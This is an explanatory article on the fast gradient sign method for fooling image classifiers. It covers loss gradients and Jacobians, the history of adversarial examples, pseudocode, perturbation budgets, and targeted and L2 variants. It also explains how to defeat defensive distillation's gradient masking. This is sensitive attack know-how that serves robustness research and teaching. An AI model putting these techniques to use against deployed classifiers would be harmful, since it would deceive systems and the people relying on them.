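# The fast gradient sign method: how the attack works and why many small input sensitivities add up

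## Adversarial examples, loss gradients and the Jacobian

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a way to make a trained classifier err. It takes an input that the classifier labels correctly, such as a photograph, and moves every input value up or down by the same small amount, using the sign of a derivative to choose each direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as a quick way to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed by a small amount so that a model gets them wrong. Lecture notes from MIT show a typical case, in which a classifier labels a picture of a pig as an airliner after noise too faint to see is added.

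Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, call FGSM the simplest attack and explain that it works by adding up the nonzero components of the classifier's input-output Jacobian "with a consistent sign". On this account, no single pixel has to matter much, because many small sensitivities each contribute a little in the same direction, and their sum is large enough to change the classifier's answer.

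### From pixels to a loss

An image classifier is a function whose input x is a list of d numbers, one for each pixel of a grey image or three for each pixel of a colour image. The images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits used throughout this literature, are grey and measure 28 by 28 pixels, so d is 784. The output is a list of C scores, one for each class, called logits and written z₁ to z_C. C is 10 for MNIST and 1,000 for the standard version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest logit.

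A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the whole list into probabilities that sum to one:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into three classes, cat, dog and ship, and gives one photograph the logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Training requires a single number that measures how wrong the classifier is, usually the cross-entropy loss, L = −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability assigned to the correct class y. The loss is −ln 0.665, or about 0.41, if the photograph shows a cat, and about 2.41 if it shows a ship.

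### Two gradients of the same loss

The loss depends on two things, the input and the network's parameters (its weights). During training, software holds the examples fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and moves the parameters a small step against that gradient, so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the input so that the loss rises. For this the attacker needs the loss gradient g, a vector of d derivatives:

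g_i = ∂L/∂x_i

Brightening pixel i raises the loss if g_i is positive, and darkening it raises the loss if g_i is negative. A tutorial from PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, describes the attack as using the same backpropagated gradients as training, but to adjust the input data to raise the loss instead of adjusting the weights to lower it.

Backpropagation computes all d entries of g in a single backward pass, however large d is. In the forward pass, the network computes its output layer by layer, and the software stores the intermediate values. The backward pass starts from the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits and applies the chain rule one layer at a time, back to the first layer. Training can stop there, since it already has the derivatives for the weights. One more application of the chain rule gives the derivatives for the pixels, which are the entries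 of g. Estimating g by changing one pixel value at a time and rerunning the network would take 784 extra runs for an MNIST digit and about 150,000 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph.

### The input-output Jacobian

The loss gradient describes how one number, the loss, responds to the input. The input-output Jacobian J holds finer information, namely how each logit responds to each input value. It has a row for every class and a column for every input value, with entries

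J_{c,i} = ∂z_c/∂x_i

For the three-class classifier above, looking at a tiny image of four pixels, the Jacobian might be as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Dog | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Ship | 0.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

The 2.0 in the top left corner means that brightening pixel 1 by 0.01 raises the cat logit by about 0.02. The −1.0 below it means that the same brightening lowers the dog logit by about 0.01. In a linear classifier, these entries are the weights, so they are the same for every image. In a deep network they change with the image, so the table holds for only one input.

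When several pixels change at once, by amounts r₁ to r_d, their effects on a logit add up, at least approximately:

z_c(x + r) ≈ z_c(x) + J_{c,1} r₁ + … + J_{c,d} r_d

This is a first-order approximation, which treats the function as a straight line near the starting point. Hoffman and colleagues derive it from a Taylor expansion. The omitted terms shrink with the square of the perturbation, so for small enough changes the Jacobian alone determines how stable the prediction is. The derivation does not show how small the changes must be for a given network.

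The chain rule connects the Jacobian to the loss gradient:

g_i = Σ_c (∂L/∂z_c) · J_{c,i}

Each entry of g is a weighted sum down one column of the table. With softmax and cross-entropy, the weight is p_c for each wrong class c and p_y − 1 for the correct class y. For the cat photograph, the weights are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090, which gives a loss gradient of about (−0.91, 0.62, 0.11, −0.03). Pixel 1 affects the loss most because darkening it both lowers the cat logit and raises the dog logit. Pixel 4 hardly affects the loss, although it has a sizeable effect on the ship logit.

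The full Jacobian takes more computation than g does. Each row is the gradient of a different logit and needs its own backward pass, so the exact computation takes C passes, an overhead that Hoffman and colleagues consider prohibitive for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. An attacker doesn't need the full Jacobian, because backpropagation computes the weighted column sums directly. Goodfellow and colleagues write J for the loss, so J in their formulas does not mean the Jacobian.

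### How large a change, and what the attacker knows

Whether a change counts as small depends on how it is measured. The perturbation r = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) has a max norm of 0.04, which is its largest absolute entry. Its L1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries, 0.07. Its L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of 0.03² + 0.04², which is 0.05. The three norms can differ much more on inputs with many entries. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.01, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, gives a max norm of 0.01, an L2 norm of 0.28 and an L1 norm of 7.84. Shifting one pixel by 0.28 gives the same L2 norm and leaves a visible grey dot.

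FGSM limits the perturbation by its max norm, so the attacker may change every input value at once, each by at most the perturbation budget ε. Goodfellow and colleagues justify this choice by the precision of the data. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. If two images differ by less than that at every pixel, there is no good reason for a classifier to treat them differently.

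*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2025, sets out an official vocabulary for describing an attacker's knowledge and aims. It classes FGSM as an evasion attack, which alters the inputs to a trained model, whereas a poisoning attack interferes with training. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture, parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most send it inputs and see its predictions. Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions; the main reason to study them is to test a system against the worst case. FGSM requires less than the full knowledge in the white-box definition, because the attacker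 only has to be able to compute g at the chosen input.

An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses in advance which wrong class the model should predict, and untargeted if any wrong class will do. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) points out that one can treat every attack as targeted by allowing a set of target labels instead of a single one. Basic FGSM is untargeted. It increases the loss on the correct class, and the model then predicts whichever class has the highest logit.

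### The 2013 discovery and the L-BFGS attack

Attacks on classifiers are older than the interest in deep networks. As Vassilev and colleagues recount, researchers had shown by 2004 that spammers could get past linear filters by altering their messages, and in 2013 two groups independently used gradients to search for inputs that fool a classifier. Biggio and colleagues attacked linear classifiers, support vector machines and small neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues attacked deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013).

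Szegedy and colleagues posed a targeted problem. Given an image x and a wrong label l, find the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm such that the classifier assigns l to x + r, while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. An exact solution is generally out of reach for a neural network, so they minimised a substitute,

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

where the first term penalises large changes and the second is low when the classifier favours the label l. The constant c sets the exchange rate between the two, and a search over c looks for a small change that still produces the wrong label. The minimiser was L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno), a general-purpose optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from a run of successive gradients. Each step takes at least one forward and one backward pass, and each new value of c starts another minimisation. Goodfellow and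 colleagues later gave this expense as the reason why training networks on such examples had not been practical.

The attack was slow, but for every network and image they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example that was hard to distinguish by eye from the original. They showed a random selection of examples for AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier of the time, all of which the network labelled as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 such examples, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel, was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image.

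In their MNIST experiments, an average adversarial distortion of 0.058 reduced the training-image accuracy of a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each to zero. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors on the same network, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. Even at a standard deviation of 1, where a person can barely read the digits, the classifier was right about half the time. The damage therefore depends far more on a perturbation's direction than on its size, and directions that do serious damage are so rare that random sampling almost never finds one.

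Nor were the examples a quirk of one network. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into halves and trained a network on each. Adversarial examples made for the first network caused only 5.9% errors on the second, against about 2% on clean images. After the researchers scaled the same perturbations up to a distortion of 0.1, the error rate on the second network rose to 43%, while random noise of that size produced 2.7%. Two networks that had not seen a single training image in common were evidently sensitive to some of the same directions. (These were all small networks without convolutional layers, the kind that most image classifiers use. The evidence on AlexNet was less systematic.)

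A network that labels new images accurately seems to have learned something about what they show, so it was puzzling that a change too small to see could alter its answer. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might occupy pockets of extremely low probability, scattered through the input space much as the rational numbers are scattered among the reals. Ordinary test data would then almost never include one, even though one lies close to almost every image. They added that they had no deep understanding of how often such pockets occur. They also calculated, for each layer of AlexNet, an upper limit on how much it can magnify a difference between two inputs. The limits for the eight main layers multiply to roughly 790,000, which leaves room for a tiny change to grow into a huge one. The researchers stressed that large limits do not prove that adversarial examples exist,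 although small ones would rule them out.

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues described the cause as a mystery and said that most speculation had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. A result from 2013 already counted against that explanation. A softmax classifier with no hidden layers, whose logits are linear in the pixels, lost all its accuracy at a distortion of 0.062, almost the same distortion as for the network with two hidden layers. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that approximately linear behaviour in a space with many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples, and they offered the success of FGSM as evidence. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still wrote only of "possible explanations", and the one they mentioned was that models rely on features that do not match human perception, rather than linearity.

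## How the attack works, step by step

FGSM replaces the long minimisation of the L-BFGS attack with a single formula:

x′ = clip(x + ε · sign(g))

Goodfellow and colleagues took the first-order approximation of the loss and solved for the perturbation that raises it most within the perturbation budget ε. The solution is ε · sign(g), where g is the loss gradient. Common implementations also clip the altered input x′ so that it is still a valid image, a step that isn't in the original formula.

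In pseudocode, for pixel values between 0 and 1:

```
z  ← model(x)                  forward pass
L  ← cross_entropy(z, y)       loss on the true label y
g  ← ∂L/∂x                     backward pass, down to the pixels
x′ ← x + ε · sign(g)           one step of size ε for each pixel
x′ ← min(1, max(0, x′))        clip to the valid range
```

Suppose the four-pixel cat photograph has pixel values of 0.40, 0.95, 0.20 and 0.03, and the attacker sets ε to 0.1. As before, the loss on the label "cat" is 0.41 and g ≈ (−0.91, 0.62, 0.11, −0.03). The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, (−1, +1, +1, −1), so pixel 4 moves as far as pixel 1 although its effect on the loss is nearly thirty times smaller. Adding 0.1 times these signs to the pixel values produces (0.30, 1.05, 0.30, −0.07). The second and fourth values are outside the valid range of 0 to 1, so they are clipped to give (0.30,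 1.00, 0.30, 0.00).

If the Jacobian stays constant over this distance, the cat's probability falls from 0.665 to 0.567 and the loss rises to 0.57, but the classifier still predicts "cat". With ε at 0.3, the dog logit exceeds the cat logit and the attack succeeds. The formula doesn't test whether the new image fools the classifier. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio point out in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016) that neither FGSM nor its iterated versions guarantee a misclassification.

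The attack takes one forward and one backward pass per image, according to Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Checking whether the attack worked takes one more forward pass, on x′. Inkawhich (2018), in the PyTorch tutorial *Adversarial Example Generation*, runs the attack on the 10,000 MNIST test images, one at a time, for seven values of ε including zero. The whole script took about two and a half minutes on a graphics processor. It could be faster, since the same calculation works on a whole batch of images at once.

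### Pixel scale and the choice of ε

A value of ε only has meaning relative to a pixel scale. Many classifiers take normalised pixel values instead of values between 0 and 1. Inkawhich's MNIST model, for example, first subtracts 0.1307 from each value and divides by 0.3081, the mean and standard deviation of the data. The software computes the gradient on this normalised scale, but ε and the valid pixel range refer to the original one. Inkawhich's code therefore undoes the normalisation, adds ε · sign(g), clips to the range from 0 to 1, and normalises again before it reclassifies the image.

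The attack can use a gradient computed on one scale for a step on another, because the two gradients differ only by a positive factor, which doesn't change the signs. But adding ε on the wrong scale changes the size of the perturbation. A step of 0.3 on the normalised scale is only about 0.09 on the original one, so the classifier would look more robust than it is.

The TensorFlow tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM* attacks MobileNetV2, an ImageNet classifier whose inputs range from −1 to 1. It therefore clips the perturbed image to that range, and its ε of 0.1 is equivalent to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kurakin and colleagues state ε in 8-bit pixel values, which range from 0 to 255. The table converts some published values of ε to this 8-bit scale.

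| Source | Data | ε as stated | Pixel range | ε in 8-bit steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | MNIST | 0.25 | 0 to 1 | 64 |
| Inkawhich | MNIST | 0.05 to 0.3 | 0 to 1 | 13 to 77 |
| Kurakin and colleagues | ImageNet | up to 16 in most experiments | 0 to 255 | up to 16 |
| TensorFlow | ImageNet | 0.01 to 0.15 | −1 to 1 | 1.3 to 19 |

Some values of ε can't be converted to 8-bit steps without knowing how the images were preprocessed. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.1 on preprocessed images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

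The budgets for MNIST are far larger than those for photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues justify theirs by arguing that each pixel of a digit essentially records ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate a change of 0.25 in either direction, and people can still read the altered digits easily. An argument based on the precision of 8-bit storage would allow a change of only one step.

A larger ε usually lowers accuracy more, and it makes the perturbation easier to see. In Inkawhich's test, accuracy falls from 99.1% without an attack to 87.4% at an ε of 0.1 and 14.1% at 0.3. The perturbations start to be noticeable at 0.15 and are obvious at 0.3, though the digits remain legible. On photographs, raising ε can make little difference. When Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, the smallest ε they tried, 2 pixel steps, halved its accuracy, which then stayed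 at about the same level up to 32 steps. Accuracy approached zero only as ε grew to 128, when the noise made the images unrecognisable to people too. Kurakin's group kept later experiments to 16 steps or fewer, where a viewer sees at most slight noise. Mucsányi and colleagues advise researchers to use the same ε across studies, because results at different values aren't comparable.

### Clipping, zero gradients and the choice of label

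Clipping affects pixels that are already close to black or white. If a pixel is at 0 and its gradient entry is negative, the step would make it darker than black, so clipping cancels the whole change. The same happens to a white pixel with a positive gradient entry. The effect is largest on MNIST, where nearly every pixel is at or near one end of the range and clipping removes almost all of any step toward that end. Photographs have more intermediate values, so clipping removes less of the perturbation. Because of clipping, the loss rises by less than the unclipped formula gives. In the cat example, the first-order increase drops from 0.17 to 0.13.

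Kurakin and colleagues use a clipping function that keeps each pixel in the valid range and within ε of its original value. A single FGSM step already stays within ε, so the second limit is needed only when an attacker takes several steps, as in PGD.

FGSM leaves a pixel unchanged if its gradient entry is zero, because the sign of zero is zero. An entry as small as 10⁻³⁰ still has a sign of 1, as long as the computer can represent it. The weights that combine the Jacobian entries into g all approach zero as the classifier grows more confident in the correct class. If the correct logit exceeds every other logit by about 100, the weights are too small for the standard 32-bit number format, so the whole gradient becomes zero and FGSM returns the original image.

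Katzir and Elovici (2019) explain in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* how a defence called defensive distillation produces this failure. It trains a second network to reproduce the probabilities of a first, dividing the logits by a "temperature" such as 30. The second network compensates by learning larger logits. After training, the temperature returns to 1, so the softmax gives the top class a probability of almost exactly one. The network then appears robust although adversarial examples still exist, a condition known as gradient masking. Hoffman and colleagues trained a network at a temperature of 100 and found that it seemed to resist FGSM when they computed the gradient at a temperature of 1, but proved fragile when they attacked it at 100.

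The last choice is which label to use. The pseudocode uses the true label, but *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) recommends the model's own most likely label to avoid label leaking, in which a model trained on FGSM examples learns to infer the true label from the perturbation. IBM's attack library, documented in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), uses the predicted label by default. The two labels are identical when the model classifies an image correctly, so the choice affects only images it misclassifies. For those, using the predicted label pushes the image away from the wrong answer and may accidentally correct the prediction. Inkawhich avoids this by attacking only images that the model classifies correctly.

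### The panda and the gibbon

The best-known FGSM example is a photograph of a panda that Goodfellow and colleagues fed to GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. They computed the loss gradient with respect to the image, took the sign of every entry, multiplied the signs by 0.007, and added the result to the image. GoogLeNet labelled the new image a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, though to a person it still looks like the same panda. Each pixel's red, green and blue values get their own signs, so one pixel may become slightly redder and less blue while its neighbour changes in the opposite way. This is why the perturbation looks like coloured static at higher contrast.

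According to the caption, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts pixel values to real numbers. The caption doesn't give the conversion. If the converted values ran from 0 to 1, one 8-bit step would be 1/255, or about 0.0039, and 0.007 would be nearly two steps. A range of −1 to 1 fits the caption better, because one step would be 2/255, or about 0.0078. In that case, a colour value of 130 would have become roughly 129 or 131.

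One step is also the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. An attacker who saves x′ in 8-bit form has to round every value to a whole step, which would erase a uniform change of less than half a step. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) note in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that some perturbations that fool a model accepting 32-bit inputs are too small for 8-bit values to record. The panda perturbation is just about large enough to store. Because the panda is a single chosen picture, it shows that a change of this size can fool a model, but not how often.

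### What makes FGSM the simplest attack

Hoffman and colleagues call the white-box, untargeted form of FGSM the "simplest" attack. Kurakin and colleagues and Mucsányi and colleagues, slightly more carefully, call it one of the simplest. Adding random noise is simpler, but it doesn't use the model and does far less damage.

Among attacks that use gradients, FGSM leaves the attacker very little to decide. It computes one gradient, takes one step, accepts any wrong class, and has only ε to set. ε is mostly the limit on how much the input may change, which any attack with a fixed budget requires. The L-BFGS attack needs a target label and a search over the constant c, and PGD needs a step size and a number of steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a slower method that looks for the smallest change that works, has five main settings in the CleverHans library: a confidence margin, a learning rate, an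 initial constant, and limits on two nested loops.

Mucsányi and colleagues point out that x′ need not be the most damaging image within the budget. FGSM also uses the full budget on every image, even when a much smaller change would have flipped the label. Nicolae and colleagues describe an extension that tries a small ε first and raises it in equal increments until the label changes or ε reaches a maximum. This finds smaller perturbations, but it adds a search and two more settings.

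### Targeted and L2 versions

To make the attack targeted, the attacker picks a class t, computes the gradient of the loss for that class, and subtracts its sign:

x′ = clip(x − ε · sign(∂L_t/∂x)), where L_t = −ln p_t

Subtracting lowers the loss for t and so makes t more probable. For the cat photograph with "ship" as the target, the gradient is about (1.09, −0.88, 1.61, −1.03), so the attack darkens pixels 1 and 3 and brightens pixels 2 and 4. The untargeted attack moved pixels 3 and 4 the other way. Brightening pixel 3 mainly raises the dog logit, which is useful if any error will do, but it lowers the ship logit.

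Kurakin and colleagues target either a random class or the class that the model considers least likely. One reason is that ImageNet has many near-identical classes, so an untargeted attack often only makes the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another, which is a less serious error than mistaking a dog for an aeroplane.

The targeted version also works on defensively distilled networks. The weight on the target's row of the Jacobian is p_t − 1, which is close to −1 when the model gives the target a very low probability, so the gradient stays large. Katzir and Elovici, who used a version of MNIST reduced to two digits, conclude that distillation is highly effective against untargeted attacks but unsuitable against targeted ones. With two classes, the gradients of the targeted and untargeted losses point in exactly opposite directions, so in exact arithmetic both versions of FGSM would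 produce the same image. The protection against untargeted attacks therefore comes entirely from rounding, and the temperature change that Hoffman and colleagues used removes it.

The L2 version keeps the attack untargeted but limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of its largest entry:

x′ = clip(x + ε · g/‖g‖₂)

Dividing g by its own L2 norm ‖g‖₂ gives it a length of 1, and multiplying by ε gives the perturbation a length of ε before clipping. Changing all four pixels of the cat photograph by 0.1 gives a perturbation of length 0.2. The L2 attack with the same length changes them by about −0.16, 0.11, 0.02 and −0.01, and so concentrates on the pixels with the most influence. Nicolae and colleagues mention the name "fast gradient method" for this version, since the sign has gone. (Their printed formula for it lacks a minus sign that their definitions require. Taken literally,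 it would make the untargeted attack lower the loss.)

Under a max-norm limit, using the sign of the gradient gives the largest increase in the first-order approximation of the loss, although Mucsányi and colleagues regard the choice between sign and magnitude as an empirical one that matters little in high dimensions. Max-norm and L2 limits are also on different scales. An ε of 0.25 in the max norm, for example, allows an MNIST perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 7.

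Papernot and colleagues print the FGSM formula without the sign function, as x + ε · g. The size of this perturbation depends on the size of the gradient, so the formula is neither FGSM nor the L2 version, both of which fix the size. If a more confident classifier had a gradient a thousand times smaller at the same image, the perturbation would also be a thousand times smaller, whereas FGSM would still change every pixel by the same amount. A large gradient could move a pixel by much more than ε. The omission is probably a misprint, since the method appears in the report under its usual name. Anyone who implemented the formula as printed would have a weak attack on confident classifiers and could mistake the attack's failures for robustness. CleverHans, as a library of reference attacks, is meant to prevent that error.

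## Why the Jacobian entries add up instead of cancelling

The claim that FGSM adds up nonzero Jacobian components "with a consistent sign" comes from Hoffman and colleagues, who write the change to input value i, before clipping, as

r_i = ε · sign(Σ_c (∂L/∂z_c) · J_{c,i})

The claim that the Jacobian entries add up involves two sums. The sum over classes is inside the sign function. The chain rule determines this sum and the attacker can't influence it. Its terms can have opposite signs and partly cancel. The sum over inputs isn't in the formula, because it happens only when the network processes the altered image and all d changes combine into one change in the loss. The terms of this second sum all have the same sign, so they add up.

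### The sum over classes

The sign function is applied to the loss gradient g_i, in which each wrong class c has weight p_c and the true class y has weight p_y − 1. In *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss*, Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018) write these weights as the softmax output minus the label, where the label is a list of C numbers with 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class.

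*Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) splits the same gradient into the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients, minus the gradient of the true class's logit. Since the probabilities sum to one, p_y − 1 equals minus the total probability of the wrong classes, and a little rearranging gives

g_i = Σ_{c≠y} p_c · (J_{c,i} − J_{y,i})

Each bracket measures how fast wrong class c gains on the true class as input i increases. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so if brightening a pixel raises every logit by the same amount, all the brackets are zero and so is g_i, even though the pixel's whole column of the Jacobian is nonzero. FGSM therefore exploits only the nonzero components that change the wrong classes' logits relative to the true class's.

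Cancellation happens when brightening a pixel raises the logit of one wrong class and lowers that of another, relative to the correct class. In the cat photograph, brightening pixel 4 lowers the dog logit by 0.5 per unit and raises the ship logit by 1.0, both relative to the cat logit. Multiplying these changes by the probabilities of dog and ship, 0.245 and 0.090, gives −0.12 and +0.09, which add up to a gradient entry of only −0.03.

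Little cancels when a single wrong class r holds nearly all the probability not assigned to the true class y. The gradient entry is then close to p_r · (J_{r,i} − J_{y,i}), and its sign depends only on whether increasing pixel i raises the logit of r relative to that of y. The untargeted attack then amounts to a targeted attack towards r.

### The sum over inputs

To first order, a perturbation r changes the loss by g₁r₁ + … + g_d r_d. FGSM sets r_i to ε · sign(g_i), and a number multiplied by its own sign is its absolute value, so the loss rises by about

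ε · (|g₁| + … + |g_d|) = ε · ‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁ is the L1 norm of the gradient. No term in this sum can be negative.

The "consistent sign" comes from the perturbation, which matches the sign of each g_i, so the Jacobian entries don't need to share a sign.

An invented classifier with four inputs and three classes illustrates the two sums. It assigns an image the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The true class is class 1, and the Jacobian is as follows.

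| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 (true) | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Class 2 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Class 3 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.7 | 0.6 |

Seven entries are positive and five are negative. The class weights are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The next table shows each Jacobian entry multiplied by its class weight, the column sums that form g, and the result of applying FGSM with an ε of 0.1.

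| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, weight −0.3 | −0.30 | 0.15 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Class 2, weight 0.2 | −0.12 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Class 3, weight 0.1 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Loss gradient g | −0.40 | 0.30 | −0.29 | 0.20 |
| FGSM step | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Effect on the loss | +0.040 | +0.030 | +0.029 | +0.020 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.119. Some cancellation occurred within the columns for inputs 1, 2 and 3. The absolute values of the twelve products sum to 1.33, whereas the L1 norm of g is 1.19, so summing over classes cancelled about a tenth of the total, while summing over inputs cancelled nothing. If the attacker had instead raised all four inputs by 0.1, the effects would have been −0.040, +0.030, −0.029 and +0.020, and the loss would have fallen by 0.019.

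### What happens to the individual logits

Every term is guaranteed to be non-negative for the loss, but some terms can be negative for a single logit. In the example, the true class's logit falls by 0.25, and every input contributes to the fall. Class 2's logit rises by 0.18, because three inputs raise it by a total of 0.19 and input 3 lowers it by 0.01. Class 3's logit rises by 0.08, because inputs 3 and 4 raise it by 0.13 while inputs 1 and 2 lower it by 0.05. Multiplying the three logit changes by the class weights gives 0.075 + 0.036 + 0.008, which is again 0.119.

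FGSM can even lower the logit of a wrong class. With the same ε, attacking the cat photograph raises the dog logit by 0.40 and lowers the ship logit by 0.15. Dog is the more likely error, so the rise in its logit affects the loss more than the fall in the ship logit.

Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, work out the response of the logits for the L2 version of the attack, which they call FGSM although it keeps the relative sizes of the gradient entries. The change in the logits is then proportional to

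J · Jᵀ · (p − label)

where Jᵀ is the Jacobian with its rows and columns swapped. Reading from the right, the backward pass turns the class weights into a step in the input, and the network's response turns that step back into changes in the logits. The Jacobian therefore acts twice. In their simplified model of a trained network, the attack narrows the gap between the highest logit and the next on images that the network classifies correctly. Their derivation takes for granted that the first-order term dominates.

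This gap determines whether the label changes, and the rise in the loss can be a poor guide to it. In the four-input example, class 1 leads class 2 by ln(0.7/0.2), or 1.25, and the attack narrows the lead by 0.43. If the Jacobian stayed constant, an ε of about 0.29 would close the lead. If the classifier had the same Jacobian but were more confident, with probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, every class weight would shrink to a tenth of its former value, and so would g. The signs wouldn't change, so FGSM would produce the same perturbation and the same changes in the logits, but the first-order rise in the loss would fall from 0.119 to 0.012. Closing the new lead of 3.88 would take an ε of about 0.90.

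The first-order figure also tends to be too low. With the logit changes above, the probability of class 1 falls from 0.70 to 0.61, and the loss rises by 0.137. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, meaning that it curves upward, so a straight-line estimate never exceeds the true value wherever the logits are linear in the input. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, point out that networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, have such regions. The logits stay linear in the input as long as no unit switches on or off. Within such a region, FGSM raises the loss by at least ε · ‖g‖₁. How far these regions extend in trained networks has to be measured.

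### Why no other step does better to first order

The attacker wants to make g₁r₁ + … + g_d r_d as large as possible, with every r_i between −ε and ε. The limit applies to each input separately, so this is really d small problems, each with one unknown. For input i,

g_i r_i ≤ |g_i| · |r_i| ≤ ε · |g_i|

and both inequalities become equalities when r_i = ε · sign(g_i). If g_i is zero, any permitted value of r_i does equally well, and FGSM's choice of zero is as good as another. Adding up the d best terms gives ε · ‖g‖₁, and no perturbation within the budget can exceed it.

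The proof also explains why FGSM can ignore the size of each gradient entry. A max-norm limit applies to each input separately, so moving a pixel of little influence by the full ε doesn't reduce how far the others can move. The attacker may as well move it that far, and using the sizes would not improve a single first-order step. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) observes that sign-based attacks remain the preferred choice under a max-norm limit even though they discard the gradient's values, and asks whether discarding them is wise in attacks with many steps.

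The step clipped to the valid pixel range is still the best first-order step that produces a valid image. The range only shortens the interval available to each r_i, and the best choice is still the end of that interval in the direction of sign(g_i), which is where clipping puts r_i.

Finlay and colleagues state that the loss after a sign step equals the highest loss within the budget, up to an error of order ε². But Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, warn that higher-order terms may dominate for perturbations of finite size.

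Simon-Gabriel's group also prove that, for any norm used to measure the perturbation, the best attack of size ε raises the loss, to first order, by ε times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual norm of the gradient g is the largest value that g₁r₁ + … + g_d r_d can take when r has a norm of at most 1. The dual of the p-norm is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the max norm (p = ∞) and the L1 norm (p = 1) are each other's duals, and the L2 norm (p = 2) is its own.

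Roth and colleagues give the best step itself, which in the notation used here is

r_i = ε · sign(g_i) · (|g_i| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1)

Under a max-norm limit, q is 1, the exponent is zero, and only the sign remains. Under an L2 limit, q is 2 and the formula gives the L2 version of the attack. Under an L1 limit, q is infinite and the power reduces every entry except the largest to zero. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) had already listed these three solutions, and *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) builds a combined attack from them. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) obtains FGSM as the limit of the general formula as p goes to infinity.

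The FGSM step in the four-input example has a max norm of 0.1, an L2 norm of 0.2 and an L1 norm of 0.4. The table compares the best step under each of these limits.

| Limit on the step | Best first-order step | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Max norm at most 0.1 | (−0.10, 0.10, −0.10, 0.10) | 0.1 × ‖g‖₁ = 0.119 |
| L2 norm at most 0.2 | (−0.13, 0.10, −0.09, 0.07) | 0.2 × ‖g‖₂ = 0.122 |
| L1 norm at most 0.4 | (−0.40, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 × largest entry = 0.160 |

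Under an L2 or L1 limit, changing one input more leaves less room to change the others. The L1 step changes only input 1, because each unit of change there produces the largest rise. The sign step produces a rise only about 3% smaller than the best step of the same Euclidean length here, because the gradient entries are similar in size. The gap would be much wider if a few entries dominated the gradient.

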